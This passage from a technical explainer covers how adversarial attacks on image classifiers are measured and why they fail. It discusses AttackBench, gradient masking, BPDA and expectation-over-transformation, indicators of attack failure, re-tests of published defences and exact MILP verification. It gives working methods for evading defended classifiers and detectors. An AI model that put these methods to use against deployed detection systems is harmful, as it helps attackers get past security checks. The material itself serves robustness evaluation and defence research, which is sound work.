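Liu and colleagues tuned SDM's settings through extensive experiments, which is a reason for caution about its ranking among attacks. The tuning matters less for comparing the networks, since anyone can check whether a given input is misclassified and lies within the budget. The order of the training methods was also stable. Under all these attacks, on both networks, plain adversarial training came last among the four methods tested and MART second to last, although the gap between them changed under the stronger attack.

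### Measuring the solver with AttackBench

Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to measure how close different attacks come to the optimum. They collected 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks from six software libraries and from the original researchers' code. They tested these on five networks for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and four for ImageNet, using the full CIFAR-10 test set and 5,000 ImageNet photographs.

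Each implementation may make at most 2,000 calls to the network per input, counting both forward passes, which compute the output, and backward passes, which compute the gradient. Counting calls is fairer than counting iterations because some attacks restart several times or compute several gradients per step. A standard gradient attack makes one call of each kind per iteration, so the limit allows it about 1,000 iterations. One implementation of FAB, by contrast, made about 360 forward and 1,620 backward passes.

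AttackBench wraps the network to enforce the limit on calls without changing the attacks' code. Once an attack has used up its calls, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack can keep running but makes no further progress. The wrapper also records the smallest successful perturbation found, because many implementations return the last one instead.

Attacks that make the same number of calls can take very different amounts of time. Under ℓ1 on ImageNet, APGD scored slightly higher than PDPGD but took about three times as long.

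### How the optimality score works

Nobody knows the true smallest change for these networks, so Cinà and colleagues use the best available substitute. For each input, they take the smallest successful change that any of the attacks found. These distances give the security evaluation curve of an imaginary best attack. Let ε₀ be the budget at which this curve reaches zero, and let ρ be the network's accuracy on unaltered inputs, also called its clean accuracy. The score of an attack on one network, which the paper calls local optimality, is

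optimality = (ρε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρε₀ − area under the best curve)

with both areas measured from 0 to ε₀. An attack that never succeeds within ε₀ leaves the accuracy at ρ throughout, so its area is ρε₀ and its score is 0. An attack that matches the best known distance for every input scores 1.

Suppose a network classifies four inputs correctly, and the best known distances are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Then ρ = 1 and ε₀ = 4, and the best curve has an area of (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/4 = 2.5. Another attack finds changes of 1, 2 and 4 for the first three inputs and fails on the fourth. The failure counts as 4, because the curve stops there, so this attack's area is (1 + 2 + 4 + 4)/4 = 2.75. Its optimality is

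(4 − 2.75)/(4 − 2.5) = 1.25/1.5 ≈ 0.83

The printed formula has ρ(ε₀) in place of the clean accuracy. Read literally, ρ(ε₀) would be the accuracy at the largest budget, which is zero for the best attack. The example would then give 2.75/2.5 = 1.1, and worse attacks would get higher scores. The paper explains the term as the clean accuracy, which keeps the score between 0 and 1.

In the example, failing on the fourth input did not lower the attack's score, because a change of exactly 4 would have given the same area. The attack lost score only on the third input, where it found 4 instead of 3. If the best known distance for the fourth input were 40 instead of 4, the same attack would score 28.25/28.5 ≈ 0.99, although it did no better on the other three. One very robust input can therefore make every attack on a network look close to optimal, so scores for different networks are only roughly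 comparable.

A larger limitation is that the best known attack may be far from the optimum. If all the implementations fail on a network for the same reason, some of them will still score close to 1. A high score therefore supports the assumption that the solver did well but doesn't prove it.

### Which attacks came closest

Cinà and colleagues rank the attacks by global optimality, which is each implementation's average score over the networks tested on a dataset. The table lists the two best attacks in each norm on CIFAR-10.

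| Norm | Highest score | Second |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | FMN, 85.3% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 90.9% |
| ℓ2 | DDN, 92.9% | APGD, 92.9% |
| ℓ∞ | APGD aimed at several wrong classes in turn, 97.6% | APGD, 97.5% |

On ImageNet, the same attacks came first under ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, but APGD overtook PDPGD under ℓ1, by 98% to 97.3%, despite being a fixed-budget attack that AttackBench had to convert.

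An average can hide a complete failure on one network, so the next table gives ℓ∞ scores on two of the CIFAR-10 networks. One was trained on adversarial examples, and the other has a defence that disrupts its gradients.

| Attack (library) | Adversarially trained network | Network with disrupted gradients |
|---|---|---|
| APGD (AdvLib) | 97.6% | 95.8% |
| PGD (AdvLib) | 97.3% | 81.9% |
| FAB (AdvLib) | 98.4% | 0.6% |
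| DeepFool (Foolbox) | 27.0% | 0.9% |

FAB was among the best attacks on the first network and almost useless on the second. An evaluator who compared the two networks with FAB alone, even on equal terms, would greatly overstate the security of the one with disrupted gradients. The success rate at an unlimited budget would not reveal this error, because FAB found an adversarial example for 99.9% of the inputs, although the examples were much further from the originals than necessary.

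DeepFool did poorly on both networks, at 27% and 0.9%. This doesn't make the comparison fairer, because DeepFool overstates the security of both networks by large and different amounts.

### The same attack in another library

Two implementations of the same attack can also produce very different results. The original code for APGD scored 90.9% under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, while the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) scored about 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced the difference to the default number of random starting points per run, which is one in the original and five in ART. The search for the smallest budget divides its 2,000 calls among several runs, and with five starts per run the calls ran out before the search reached the smaller budgets.

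The ART version is therefore poorly suited to this test, though that doesn't make it wrong. It might do much better with more calls or fewer restarts. But evaluators often run attacks with their default settings, and one who did so here could conclude that the classifier is secure when the attack failed because its defaults use too many calls.

The 2025 summary by Cinà and colleagues attributes the 90.9% to another library, AdvLib. But in the original paper's detailed results, the original code's scores on the five networks average about 91% and AdvLib's average about 81%, which suggests that the 90.9% belongs to the original code.

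The original APGD code isn't always the best choice either. It scored 97.5% under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, but only 39.1% under ℓ∞ and 36.2% under ℓ2 on ImageNet. AdvLib's version scored 97% under ℓ∞ and 95.9% under ℓ2 on ImageNet, using the difference of logits ratio as its objective where the original used cross-entropy. An evaluator can't assume that an implementation that scores well on one dataset will score well on another.

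Bugs add to the problem. One implementation of DeepFool crashed on certain labels, and one version of FMN crashed during projection. DeepSec, an earlier benchmark that tested 16 attacks on 13 defended networks at one fixed budget, drew heavy criticism for its implementation errors.

In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues report 815 experiments, but their breakdown lists 102 implementations run on five CIFAR-10 networks and 35 on four ImageNet networks, which makes 510 + 140 = 650. The discrepancy does not affect the scores, but it leaves the size of the study unclear.

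### AutoAttack and RobustBench

None of the attacks reached 100% in AttackBench, and Cinà and colleagues conclude that evaluators should combine several. Running all 102 implementations on every new classifier would take too long. AutoAttack, introduced in the same 2020 paper as APGD, is a small, fixed combination. It runs FAB, APGD with two different objectives, and Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradient. An input counts as robust only if all of these attacks fail on it. Evaluators don't have to choose step sizes, so they can't accidentally weaken the test by choosing bad ones.

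A combination like this protects the evaluator if any one attack fails, but not if all of them fail together. On the network with disrupted gradients, FAB's poor result would not have mattered, because APGD came close to the best known distances there.

RobustBench uses AutoAttack to compare image classifiers on public leaderboards. It fixes the dataset, the norm and the budget, so the attack problem is the same for every model. It also provides the trained networks for others to test, and Cinà and colleagues took several of their targets from it. They object that it evaluates each model at a single, arbitrary budget. In the earlier example, a leaderboard at ε = 0.5 would rank B above A without showing that the order reverses at 1.0. They also mention a 2020 benchmark by Dong and colleagues that plots whole curves but leaves readers to compare them by eye.

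AutoAttack was still a standard of comparison in May 2026, when Liu and colleagues reported that SDM performed about as well and that the two together were stronger than either alone. AutoAttack therefore misses some adversarial examples that another gradient attack can find, and the robust accuracies it produces are somewhat too high. The ranking of models is unaffected if AutoAttack misses about the same share on each one. But PGD missed a larger share on MART than on plain adversarial training, so an evaluator can't assume the shares are equal, especially when two models are only a point or two apart.

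## Why gradient-based attacks fail when a successful input exists

Rounding alone can make a gradient-based attack miss an adversarial example. Suppose a developer multiplies the score in the running example by 20/3 and turns the result, s, into a probability with the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). At the input (2, 1), the logit s is 20 and the probability of "malicious" is about 0.999999998. Scaling the score doesn't move the decision boundary, so an ℓ2 change of 0.6 still reaches it.

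An attacker who tries to lower p needs its slope with respect to s, which is p(1 − p), or about 2 × 10⁻⁹. In exact arithmetic, this factor would only shorten the gradient, and the attacker could scale it back up. But neural networks often run in 32-bit arithmetic, where the largest number below 1 is about 0.99999994, so the computer rounds p to 1 and p(1 − p) to exactly zero. Scaling a zero gradient still gives zero, so the attack stays at (2, 1) whatever its budget. The gradient of s is (26.7, −20), so an attacker who lowers s instead moves in the right direction from the first step.

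This is a case of gradient masking, in which a model's input gradients are useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist. An evaluator who attacked p would conclude that the classifier withstands every budget, while one who attacked s would evade it with a change just over 0.6. (The neural networks in the 2013 PDF study probably owed some of their apparent security to the same kind of flatness.)

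### Four obstacles and their remedies

Besides flat regions, a gradient-based attack can run into poor local optima, parts of the model without a useful derivative, and randomness.

An attack can fail even when the gradient is accurate, because following it can end at a poor local optimum. Suppose the attacker may change one feature by up to 1. As the change grows, the score falls from 3 to 1 at a change of 0.3, rises to 2 at 0.6, and then falls to −1 at 1, where the attack would succeed. An attack that starts at 0 and takes small steps will stop at 0.3 and fail. More iterations won't help, but a different starting point or objective might.

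Rounding is a common operation without a useful derivative. Suppose the classifier rounds each feature to the nearest half before it computes g. Tiny changes to (2, 1) then do not affect the score, so the gradient is zero there and at almost every other point. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes this problem in quantised networks, which round their internal numbers to a small set of values.

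The attacker can get past such an operation with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack computes the score with the real rounding, but computes the gradient as if rounding returned its input unchanged. In the example, this restores the gradient of A = −g to (−4, 3). With a budget of 1, the attack then reaches (1.2, 1.6), which the classifier rounds to (1, 1.5) and scores at −2.5.

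As an example of randomness, suppose the classifier adds 0.1·sin(1000x₁ + r) to the score and draws a new r for every prediction. This changes the score by at most 0.1, so (1.2, 1.6), with its score of −2, still evades detection. But the slope of g along x₁, normally 4, now varies between −96 and 104. An attacker who follows the gradient from a single prediction moves x₁ the wrong way almost half the time.

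With expectation over transformation (EoT), the attacker averages the objective over many random draws and follows the gradient of the average. In the example, averaging over 2,000 draws gives a slope with a typical error of about 1.6, which is small enough that the slope's sign is right more than 99% of the time. Averaging over small random changes to the input also helps against a classifier that isn't random but has a very jagged score.

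### The re-tests of 2018 and 2020

Researchers often tested new defences with attacks that were not designed to defeat them. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) describes several detectors that, in their inventors' tests, had caught adversarial examples made to fool only the classifier. The paper's attacks were designed to fool both the classifier and the detectors, and they succeeded with small perturbations even when several detectors were combined. An attack whose objective accounts for every part of the defence is called an adaptive attack.

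The best-known re-test followed a year later. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, took nine defences accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations and circumvented seven of them. They used the term "obfuscated gradients" for what had made the standard attacks fail. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists the three types they identified:

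- Shattered gradients don't exist or are wrong, because the defence contains a non-differentiable operation or is numerically unstable.
- Stochastic gradients vary because the defence randomises the network or its input.
- Exploding or vanishing gradients arise when the defence runs a network repeatedly on its own output, which amounts to differentiating through an extremely deep network.

BPDA deals with shattered gradients and EoT with stochastic ones. Athalye and colleagues handled the repeated computations with a change of variables that avoids differentiating through them.

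After 2018, researchers who proposed a defence increasingly tried to test it with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences whose inventors had tried this, and circumvented them all. No single strategy would have worked against every defence. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because someone has to study each defence and tune the attack to it.

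Developers can also cause masking unintentionally. To save time, some train a network on adversarial examples made with a single FGSM step. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) describes how such training can lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network withstands the single-step attack but loses its robustness to PGD. A plausible reason is that the network can reduce its training loss either by classifying all nearby inputs correctly or by bending the loss surface so that one large step misses the adversarial examples.

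The problem persists in newer defences. According to work cited in *Auto-ART* (2026), a review and testing toolkit, masking led to overestimates of the robustness of TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training. The review also cites a finding that evaluations of diffusion-based purification, which uses an image generator to clean up the input before classification, computed incorrect gradients. It calls the issue "still evolving" because no single procedure covers deterministic, random and multimodal systems.

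### Six failures and how to detect them

In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues turned much of this experience into automated tests. They link six failures to steps of a general gradient-based algorithm, from choosing the model to attack to returning a result. For each failure, they give an indicator that detects it and a remedy.

**Unavailable gradients** are a failure in the step that computes the gradient. The indicator for this failure triggers if the software reports an error or returns a gradient of zero, as in the sigmoid example. The usual remedy is BPDA. If the sigmoid or softmax (its equivalent for several classes) is the cause, the attacker can use the logits instead.

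**Unstable gradients** affect the same step, but the software does return a gradient, and following it doesn't improve the objective. To detect this, the evaluator draws 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 from the input and averages the relative change in the loss. The indicator triggers if this average reaches 10%. It was about 2% for an undefended network and below 0.1% for an adversarially trained one, but 41% and 100% for two defences with unstable gradients. The evaluator can remedy the problem by using EoT.

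Some attacks find an adversarial example but **return the wrong point** at the end. The attack described earlier, with steps of 0.2, alternated between changes of 0.2 and 0.4. If only the change of 0.4 fools the classifier, an attack that returns its last point succeeds after an even number of steps and fails after an odd number. Pintor and colleagues found this flaw in the PGD code of four popular libraries: CleverHans, ART, Foolbox and Torchattacks. AutoAttack has a related flaw. If it finds no adversarial example, it returns the original input, so an evaluator who runs it on a surrogate has nothing to try on the target. The indicator for this failure triggers if the returned point fails but an earlier one succeeded. The remedy is to keep the best point, as AttackBench does.

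**Stopping early** results from too few iterations or a badly chosen step size. To detect it, the evaluator records the lowest loss so far after every step and calculates how much of the total improvement came in the last ten steps. If the lowest loss falls from 10 to 2 over the whole run, and from 2.4 to 2 in the last ten steps, those steps contributed 0.4/8 = 5% of the improvement. This is above the 1% threshold, so the attack was still making progress when it stopped. The remedy is to run more iterations or take larger steps. An attack with only ten steps always triggers this indicator if it makes any progress, because its last ten steps are the entire run. That seems reasonable, since two of the defences that later re-tests broke were originally tested with only 7 and 10 steps of PGD.

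**Ignoring part of the defence** means attacking the wrong model. For example, if a defence compresses each image before classifying it, an evaluator may remove the compression to obtain a gradient and attack what remains. The indicator triggers if the resulting input fools the simplified model but not the complete defence. The remedy is an adaptive attack. Against a classifier with a detector, for instance, the attacker can compute one margin that is positive when the label is wrong and another that is positive when the detector accepts the input. The attacker can then maximise the smaller margin, which is positive only if both conditions hold.

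**Bad local optima** depend on the objective and the path the attack takes through it. To detect them, the evaluator removes the limit on ε. The feasible set then contains every valid image, including photographs of other classes, so adversarial examples certainly exist. If the attack still fails, the cause is the solver. The remedy is to change the objective, but Pintor and colleagues know of no automatic way to choose a better one or to design an adaptive attack.

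The order of the tests saves computation. Pintor and colleagues check for unavailable and unstable gradients on ten inputs before the attack, since either would make a full run pointless. After the run, they check whether the attack returned the wrong point, stopped early or ignored components. They test the unlimited attack, again on ten inputs, only if nothing else explains the failure.

### Seven defences tested again

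Pintor and colleagues then repeated the evaluations of seven published defences on 100 images each. The table gives the robust accuracy under the original type of attack and after they applied their remedies. The middle column shows the result for the better of two APGD attacks, one using cross-entropy and the other the difference of logits ratio.

| Defence | Original attack | Better APGD attack | After remedies |
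|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 28% | 9% |
| Random image transformations | 32% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector based on local changes | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 3% |

Defensive distillation has the same problem as the opening example, on a larger scale. Its training saturates the last layer of the network, so the probabilities have no usable gradient. When the attacker used the logits instead, robust accuracy fell from 95% to 1%.

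The k-winners-take-all network keeps only the largest outputs of each layer, so its loss can jump when the input changes slightly. In the second network, random image transformations make the loss vary from one prediction to the next. The original attacks found adversarial examples but discarded them for 23% of inputs to the k-winners-take-all network and 33% of inputs to the network with random transformations. The remedies for both included averaging gradients over random samples (expectation over transformation, or EoT), running more iterations and returning the best point found. The k-winners-take-all network's remaining robust accuracy of 9% may still be too high, because two indicators of attack failure continued to trigger.

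Attacking ensemble diversity, a defence that trains several networks to differ from one another, needed no new technique. The original evaluation had used ten steps of PGD, and a hundred steps reduced robust accuracy to zero. The local-change detector had been tested against a version of PGD that didn't normalise the gradient, so the steps were too small. Normalising the gradient and running more steps solved this.

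Pintor and colleagues combined a defence based on JPEG compression with a layer that distorts gradients. An earlier test of the JPEG defence had used DeepFool examples computed without the compression. DeepFool stops at the boundary, so its examples transfer poorly. BPDA and a fixed-budget attack on the whole defence reduced robust accuracy to 1%. (The paper's text gives 0.01%, which is impossible with 100 images.) Deep neural rejection adds a class for suspicious inputs, where the original attack sometimes got stuck. The repaired attack steers away from that class.

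APGD, a standard attack that requires no study of the defence, broke four of the seven defences, but only because the evaluators tried both objectives. Against distillation, robust accuracy was 99% with cross-entropy and 0% with the logits ratio. Against the local-change detector, it was 3% with cross-entropy and 68% with the logits ratio.

Two controls make the results more convincing. Ordinary PGD reduced the accuracy of an undefended network to 0% and of an adversarially trained one to 48%, and neither evaluation triggered an indicator. So the indicators don't flag every model with high robust accuracy. With 100 images per defence, the individual percentages are rough, but the falls are far too large to be sampling error.

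Pintor and colleagues also ran APGD on six more recent defences, most of them from RobustBench. With no limit on ε, the attack failed on between two and all ten of the images tested for each model, and they call all six evaluations unreliable. These failures are a good reason to try other attacks, but they are weaker evidence than the seven re-tests, because a solver can get stuck with no limit on ε even if no adversarial example exists within the evaluation's much smaller budget.

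### When no indicator triggers

Pintor and colleagues warn that a stronger attack may still reduce robust accuracy even if no indicator triggers. They compare their method to software testing, which finds known kinds of bug but can't show that a program has none.

For example, the random sine term added to the score earlier makes the gradient almost useless, but it changes a score of 3 by at most 0.1. The average relative change in the score is therefore below 10%, so the indicator for unstable gradients doesn't trigger.

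An attack can also fail because its objective is wrong, even when the gradient is accurate and the attack has converged. Liu and colleagues compared PGD with Carlini–Wagner on an adversarially trained ResNet-18. On 190 images, PGD failed and Carlini–Wagner succeeded, although PGD's results averaged 0.105 higher in cross-entropy. Such cases made up 1.5% to 3% of inputs across their experiments. None of the six indicators directly detects this problem, and the most obvious way to find it is to run another attack with a different objective.

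Another check is to run an attack that doesn't use the target's gradient. If it succeeds where the white-box attack fails, the gradient is probably the cause. *Fluently Lying* (2026) describes transfer attacks that outperform white-box ones as the main sign of obfuscated gradients. RobustBench flags an evaluation when Square Attack finds a lower robust accuracy than the gradient-based attacks do.

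The reverse result, in which PGD beats an attack that estimates gradients, is much less informative. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) uses SPSA, which estimates gradients much as NES does. SPSA was weaker than PGD on every model except one with a Laplace kernel, and the paper concludes that only this model masks its gradients. The result for the Laplace model is informative, but the conclusion about the others is too strong, because most of the SPSA attacks used only 16 samples per gradient estimate. Such a noisy attack could easily be weaker than PGD even if PGD had missed many adversarial examples.

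A robust classifier should react little to small changes in its input, so small gradients alone don't show that an attack has missed a successful input. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that the gradients of robust classifiers cluster much more closely around zero than those of non-robust ones.

Some developers now plan for masking from the start. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) acknowledges that the standard gradient of its own model poorly matches what the model computes. It therefore attacks two surrogates with smoother gradients, adds Square Attack, and reports the lowest accuracy across all the attacks. This procedure is sensible, but the paper is less convincing when it calls such models a promising direction because they challenge standard attacks, since a model can do that without being any harder to fool.

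### Training by reinforcement learning

In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) changed only how a network learns to classify images. Their training algorithm draws a label, half the time from the network's probabilities and half the time uniformly at random. It gives a reward of 1 if the label is correct and 0 if it isn't, then adjusts the weights to make rewarded labels more likely.

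A six-layer network trained this way classified 88.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 90.7% after ordinary training. Under PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 7, its accuracy was 55.8%, compared with 5% for the ordinarily trained network. Zou and colleagues also ran attacks to test whether the training had removed the adversarial examples.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Reinforcement learning |
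|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ2 budget of 7 | 5.00% | 55.77% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 | 13.35% | 15.76% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 | 0.29% | 4.18% |
| APGD with cross-entropy | 15.42% | 16.71% |
| Square Attack | 11.60% | 11.96% |
| Examples computed on the ordinary network, ℓ2 budget of 7 | 5.81% | 8.29% |

The large advantage appears only in the first row, and the figure of 55.77% is far too high. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, so if none of them changes by more than 16/255, the ℓ2 size of the perturbation is at most √3072 × 16/255 ≈ 3.5. Every perturbation from the ℓ∞ attack in the third row therefore also satisfies the ℓ2 budget of 7. That attack left only 4.18% of images correctly classified, so robust accuracy at the ℓ2 budget is at most 4.18%, and the ℓ2 attack missed adversarial examples for more than half the test images.

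Zou and colleagues accept that adversarial examples remain after reinforcement learning, and say that the training disrupts the search for them. They leave the design of an attack specifically for such networks to future work, but the standard attacks were enough to show that the examples existed. The Square Attack figures may not be independent of the earlier attacks. For each network, the two AutoAttack components listed before it have identical figures, which suggests that each figure is the accuracy left after all the attacks up to that point.

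One possible explanation is that the training makes gradients smaller and less stable. During PGD on the ordinary network, the cosine between successive gradients was about 0.8, so the attack kept moving in roughly the same direction. On the network trained this way, it was about −0.2, so successive steps partly cancelled out. There is also a proven bound on how much the loss can rise along the path PGD takes. This helps explain why PGD makes little progress, but the bound doesn't apply to adversarial examples elsewhere within the perturbation budget.

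A numerical problem could also explain the difference between the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. The ℓ∞ attack's sign step has its full size even if the gradient is extremely small. An ℓ2 step divides the gradient by its length, and software often sets a minimum for that length to avoid dividing by zero. If the gradient is shorter than this minimum, the ℓ2 attack barely moves. An evaluator could test this explanation by repeating the ℓ2 attack with an objective based on logits.

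The results for ordinary networks also give reason to doubt the ℓ2 attack. A pretrained ResNet-18 with no defence kept 67.6% robust accuracy at a budget of 7. Zou and colleagues attribute the robustness of such networks to smoother representations in deeper architectures, but a failing attack seems at least as likely an explanation. The undefended network that Pintor and colleagues tested had 0% robust accuracy at a much smaller budget.

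Zou and colleagues' stronger claim is about combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training. The combined network's robust accuracy under APGD was 36.3%, compared with 24.9% for ordinary adversarial training, and it also did better under Square Attack and transfer attacks. Some of its adversarial examples may therefore no longer exist. But reinforcement learning ran for 2,000 passes through the training data and ordinary training for 100, so the longer training could account for part of the difference. The combined network also still masks its gradients under ℓ2, since its robust accuracy was 48.6% under direct PGD but only 22.6% on examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network.

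### Reading the path of an attack

If unstable gradients can hide adversarial examples, an evaluator might try to recognise real robustness from the path that PGD takes. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded these paths for three small networks that classify pictures of clothing. One had ordinary training, and the other two had adversarial training with ℓ∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. The table gives their accuracy under 20 steps of PGD from three random starting points.

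| Training | No attack | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, budget of 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, budget of 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

Durgule argues that the loss along the path is a poor guide to robustness, but the evidence combines results from attacks of different sizes. The two adversarially trained networks had similar average final losses (0.388 and 0.440) under attacks with ε = 0.1, while their robust accuracies differed by 60 percentage points under attacks with ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.1, their robust accuracies were 73.0% and 75.3%, so the similar losses are expected and don't show that loss curves are misleading.

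The same mismatch affects the measure Durgule prefers, the number of steps before the label changes. At ε = 0.1, about 85% of the images that the first adversarially trained network classified correctly should keep their label through the whole attack, as should about 89% of those the second classified correctly. It is hard to see how this measure could separate the two networks as clearly as the paper claims. The share of images that keep their label to the last step is also another way of stating robust accuracy under that attack.

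At the first step, the average cosine similarity between successive gradients was 0.76 for the network trained with a budget of 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained with 0.2. The second network had less stable gradients but higher measured robustness. Zou and colleagues found a similar combination in a network whose adversarial examples existed but were hard for one attack to find.

Durgule's experiments don't show whether the same is true here, because they include no AutoAttack, transfer or gradient-free test. Durgule suggests AutoAttack as future work. Adversarial training with a larger budget may well have removed adversarial examples, as it has for other networks. But the 68.2% comes from PGD alone, and the low cosine is a reason to repeat the test with Square Attack and with examples computed on the other two networks.

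## What a failed attack proves, and what exact solvers add

Even if Square Attack and the transferred examples also failed on that network, their failure would not prove that its robust accuracy is 68.2%. A successful attack proves that a classifier is vulnerable at one input, because anyone can run the classifier on the changed input and see the wrong label. A failed attack rules out only the inputs it tried, and Φ(x) usually contains far more inputs than any attack can try.

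Attacks therefore give an upper bound on robust accuracy. A lower bound requires proving, for each input counted as safe, that no allowed change causes an error. Verifiers are programs that look for such proofs, which are called certificates.

Suppose a classifier labels 100 inputs correctly, an attack breaks 40 of them, and a verifier proves 45 safe. Robust accuracy on these inputs is then between 45% and 60%, and 15 inputs are undecided. A better attack could lower the 60%, and a better verifier could raise the 45%. If a second classifier's range on the same inputs is 62% to 70%, it is more robust than the first under this threat model. If its range is 50% to 58%, either classifier could be the more robust one.

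For a linear classifier, the two bounds are equal because the formula for the smallest successful change is exact. In the running example, the formula therefore also certifies that no ℓ2 change shorter than 0.6 can succeed.

### Why exact answers are hard for neural networks

Many neural networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which compute max(0, z). A ReLU is active if its input z is positive and inactive otherwise. If the evaluator knew which ReLUs were active, they could treat the network as an ordinary linear function, and the attack problem would be easy. But a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs.

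*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. The paper's algorithm extends the simplex method for linear programs. It temporarily lets ReLUs take wrong values, repairs them one by one, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when repairs aren't enough. It proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, while earlier dedicated tools had managed 10 to 20 hidden units.

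Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, left the cases to a general-purpose solver. Suppose that z, the input to a ReLU, lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. The output y then satisfies

y ≥ z, y ≥ 0, y ≤ z − l(1 − a), y ≤ u·a, with a equal to 0 or 1

If a = 0, the second and fourth conditions force y to be 0. If a = 1, the first and third force y to equal z. The rest of the network is linear, so the attack becomes a list of linear conditions with one yes-or-no variable per ReLU, called a mixed-integer linear program. Two more conditions require the changed input to lie in Φ(x) and a wrong class to score higher than the true one. Any solution is an adversarial example, and if none exists, the input is robust.

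The solver first lets each a take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem an easy linear program but allows false solutions. With l = −2 and u = 3, for example, an input of z = 0 could produce any output up to 1.2 (at a = 0.4) instead of 0. If this looser problem has no solution, the input is safe. Otherwise the solver fixes one a at 0, then at 1, and examines both cases in the same way, a method called branch and bound.

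Many ReLUs need no variable, because the bounds on z show that they are always active or always inactive within Φ(x). In one digit classifier with 48,064 ReLUs, Tjeng and colleagues found that only about 312 needed a variable for the average image.

Verifiers that compute only bounds, without splitting into cases, are faster but can fail to certify a safe input. Suppose the score is 1.5 − max(0, z) − max(0, −z), with z between −1 and 1. Only one of the two ReLUs can be active at a time, so the score never falls below 0.5. A verifier that bounds each ReLU separately allows both to equal 1 and gets a lower bound of −0.5, which leaves the input undecided. On small digit networks without robust training, the best bound-only method that Tjeng and colleagues compared could certify less than half the true smallest ℓ∞ change that causes a misclassification.

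### How much PGD missed

Exact answers allow a direct check on gradient attacks. The table shows the digit classifiers for which Tjeng and colleagues determined whether each test image could be attacked within the budget. Budgets are measured in the ℓ∞ norm, with pixel brightness between 0 and 1. "Certified training" minimises a proven upper bound on the worst-case loss. The last column, calculated from the networks' clean error rates, shows how often PGD failed on images that were correctly classified but vulnerable.

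| Network | Budget ε | Robust accuracy under PGD | Exact robust accuracy | Vulnerable images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, adversarial training | 0.1 | 90.97% | 90.26% | 12% |
| Convolutional, certified training | 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 11% |
| Convolutional, certified training | 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 18% |
| Convolutional, certified training | 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 21% |
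| Convolutional, certified training | 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 43% |

PGD's estimate of robust accuracy was within a percentage point of the true value at a budget of 0.1 but almost ten points too high at 0.4, although nobody had designed the network to mask its gradients. Each convolutional network was trained for the budget at which it was tested, so the trend reflects both larger budgets and different training. The combinations of attacks that evaluators use today would presumably miss fewer vulnerable images than PGD alone.

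PGD mostly failed on images whose nearest adversarial example was almost at the limit of the budget. In that case, fewer starting points lead to an adversarial example. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a developer could exploit this by training a network so that its adversarial examples lie just inside the budget, making it look robust to PGD. They also found that, for images equally far from an adversarial example, PGD did worse on networks trained for larger budgets. This is a problem for comparisons between classifiers, which assume that the solver does equally well on each.

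The exact method did not always finish within its limit of 20 minutes per image. For one digit classifier with only 500 ReLUs, it left 16.45% of the images undecided, so that network's robust accuracy was between 69.19% and 85.64%. For a colour-photograph classifier with 107,496 ReLUs, it left only 0.31% undecided. The larger network had more open ReLUs per image, about 1,900 compared with 300, but its bounds alone ruled out about seven of the nine wrong classes, while the smaller network's bounds ruled out none.

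Another verifier had certified 372 of the images that timed out on the small network. Counting them raises the lower bound to about 72.9%, so combining verifiers helps for the same reason that combining attacks does.

### Exact attacks on decision trees

When a gradient attack on a neural network fails, it may have failed because of a poor step size or starting point. That explanation doesn't apply to decision trees, which have no useful gradient. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) solved the minimum-norm problem exactly for classifiers that add up the outputs of many trees, in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*.

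Suppose the score is the sum of two trees. The first outputs −2 if x₁ < 1.5 and 2 otherwise. The second outputs −3 if x₂ ≥ 1.8 and 1 otherwise. At (2, 1) the score is 3 and the gradient is zero, so a gradient attack stays where it is. Let p₁ = 1 if the attacker moves x₁ below 1.5, and p₂ = 1 if they raise x₂ to 1.8. Under ℓ1, the attacker then has to

minimise 0.5p₁ + 0.8p₂, subject to 3 − 4p₁ − 4p₂ < 0

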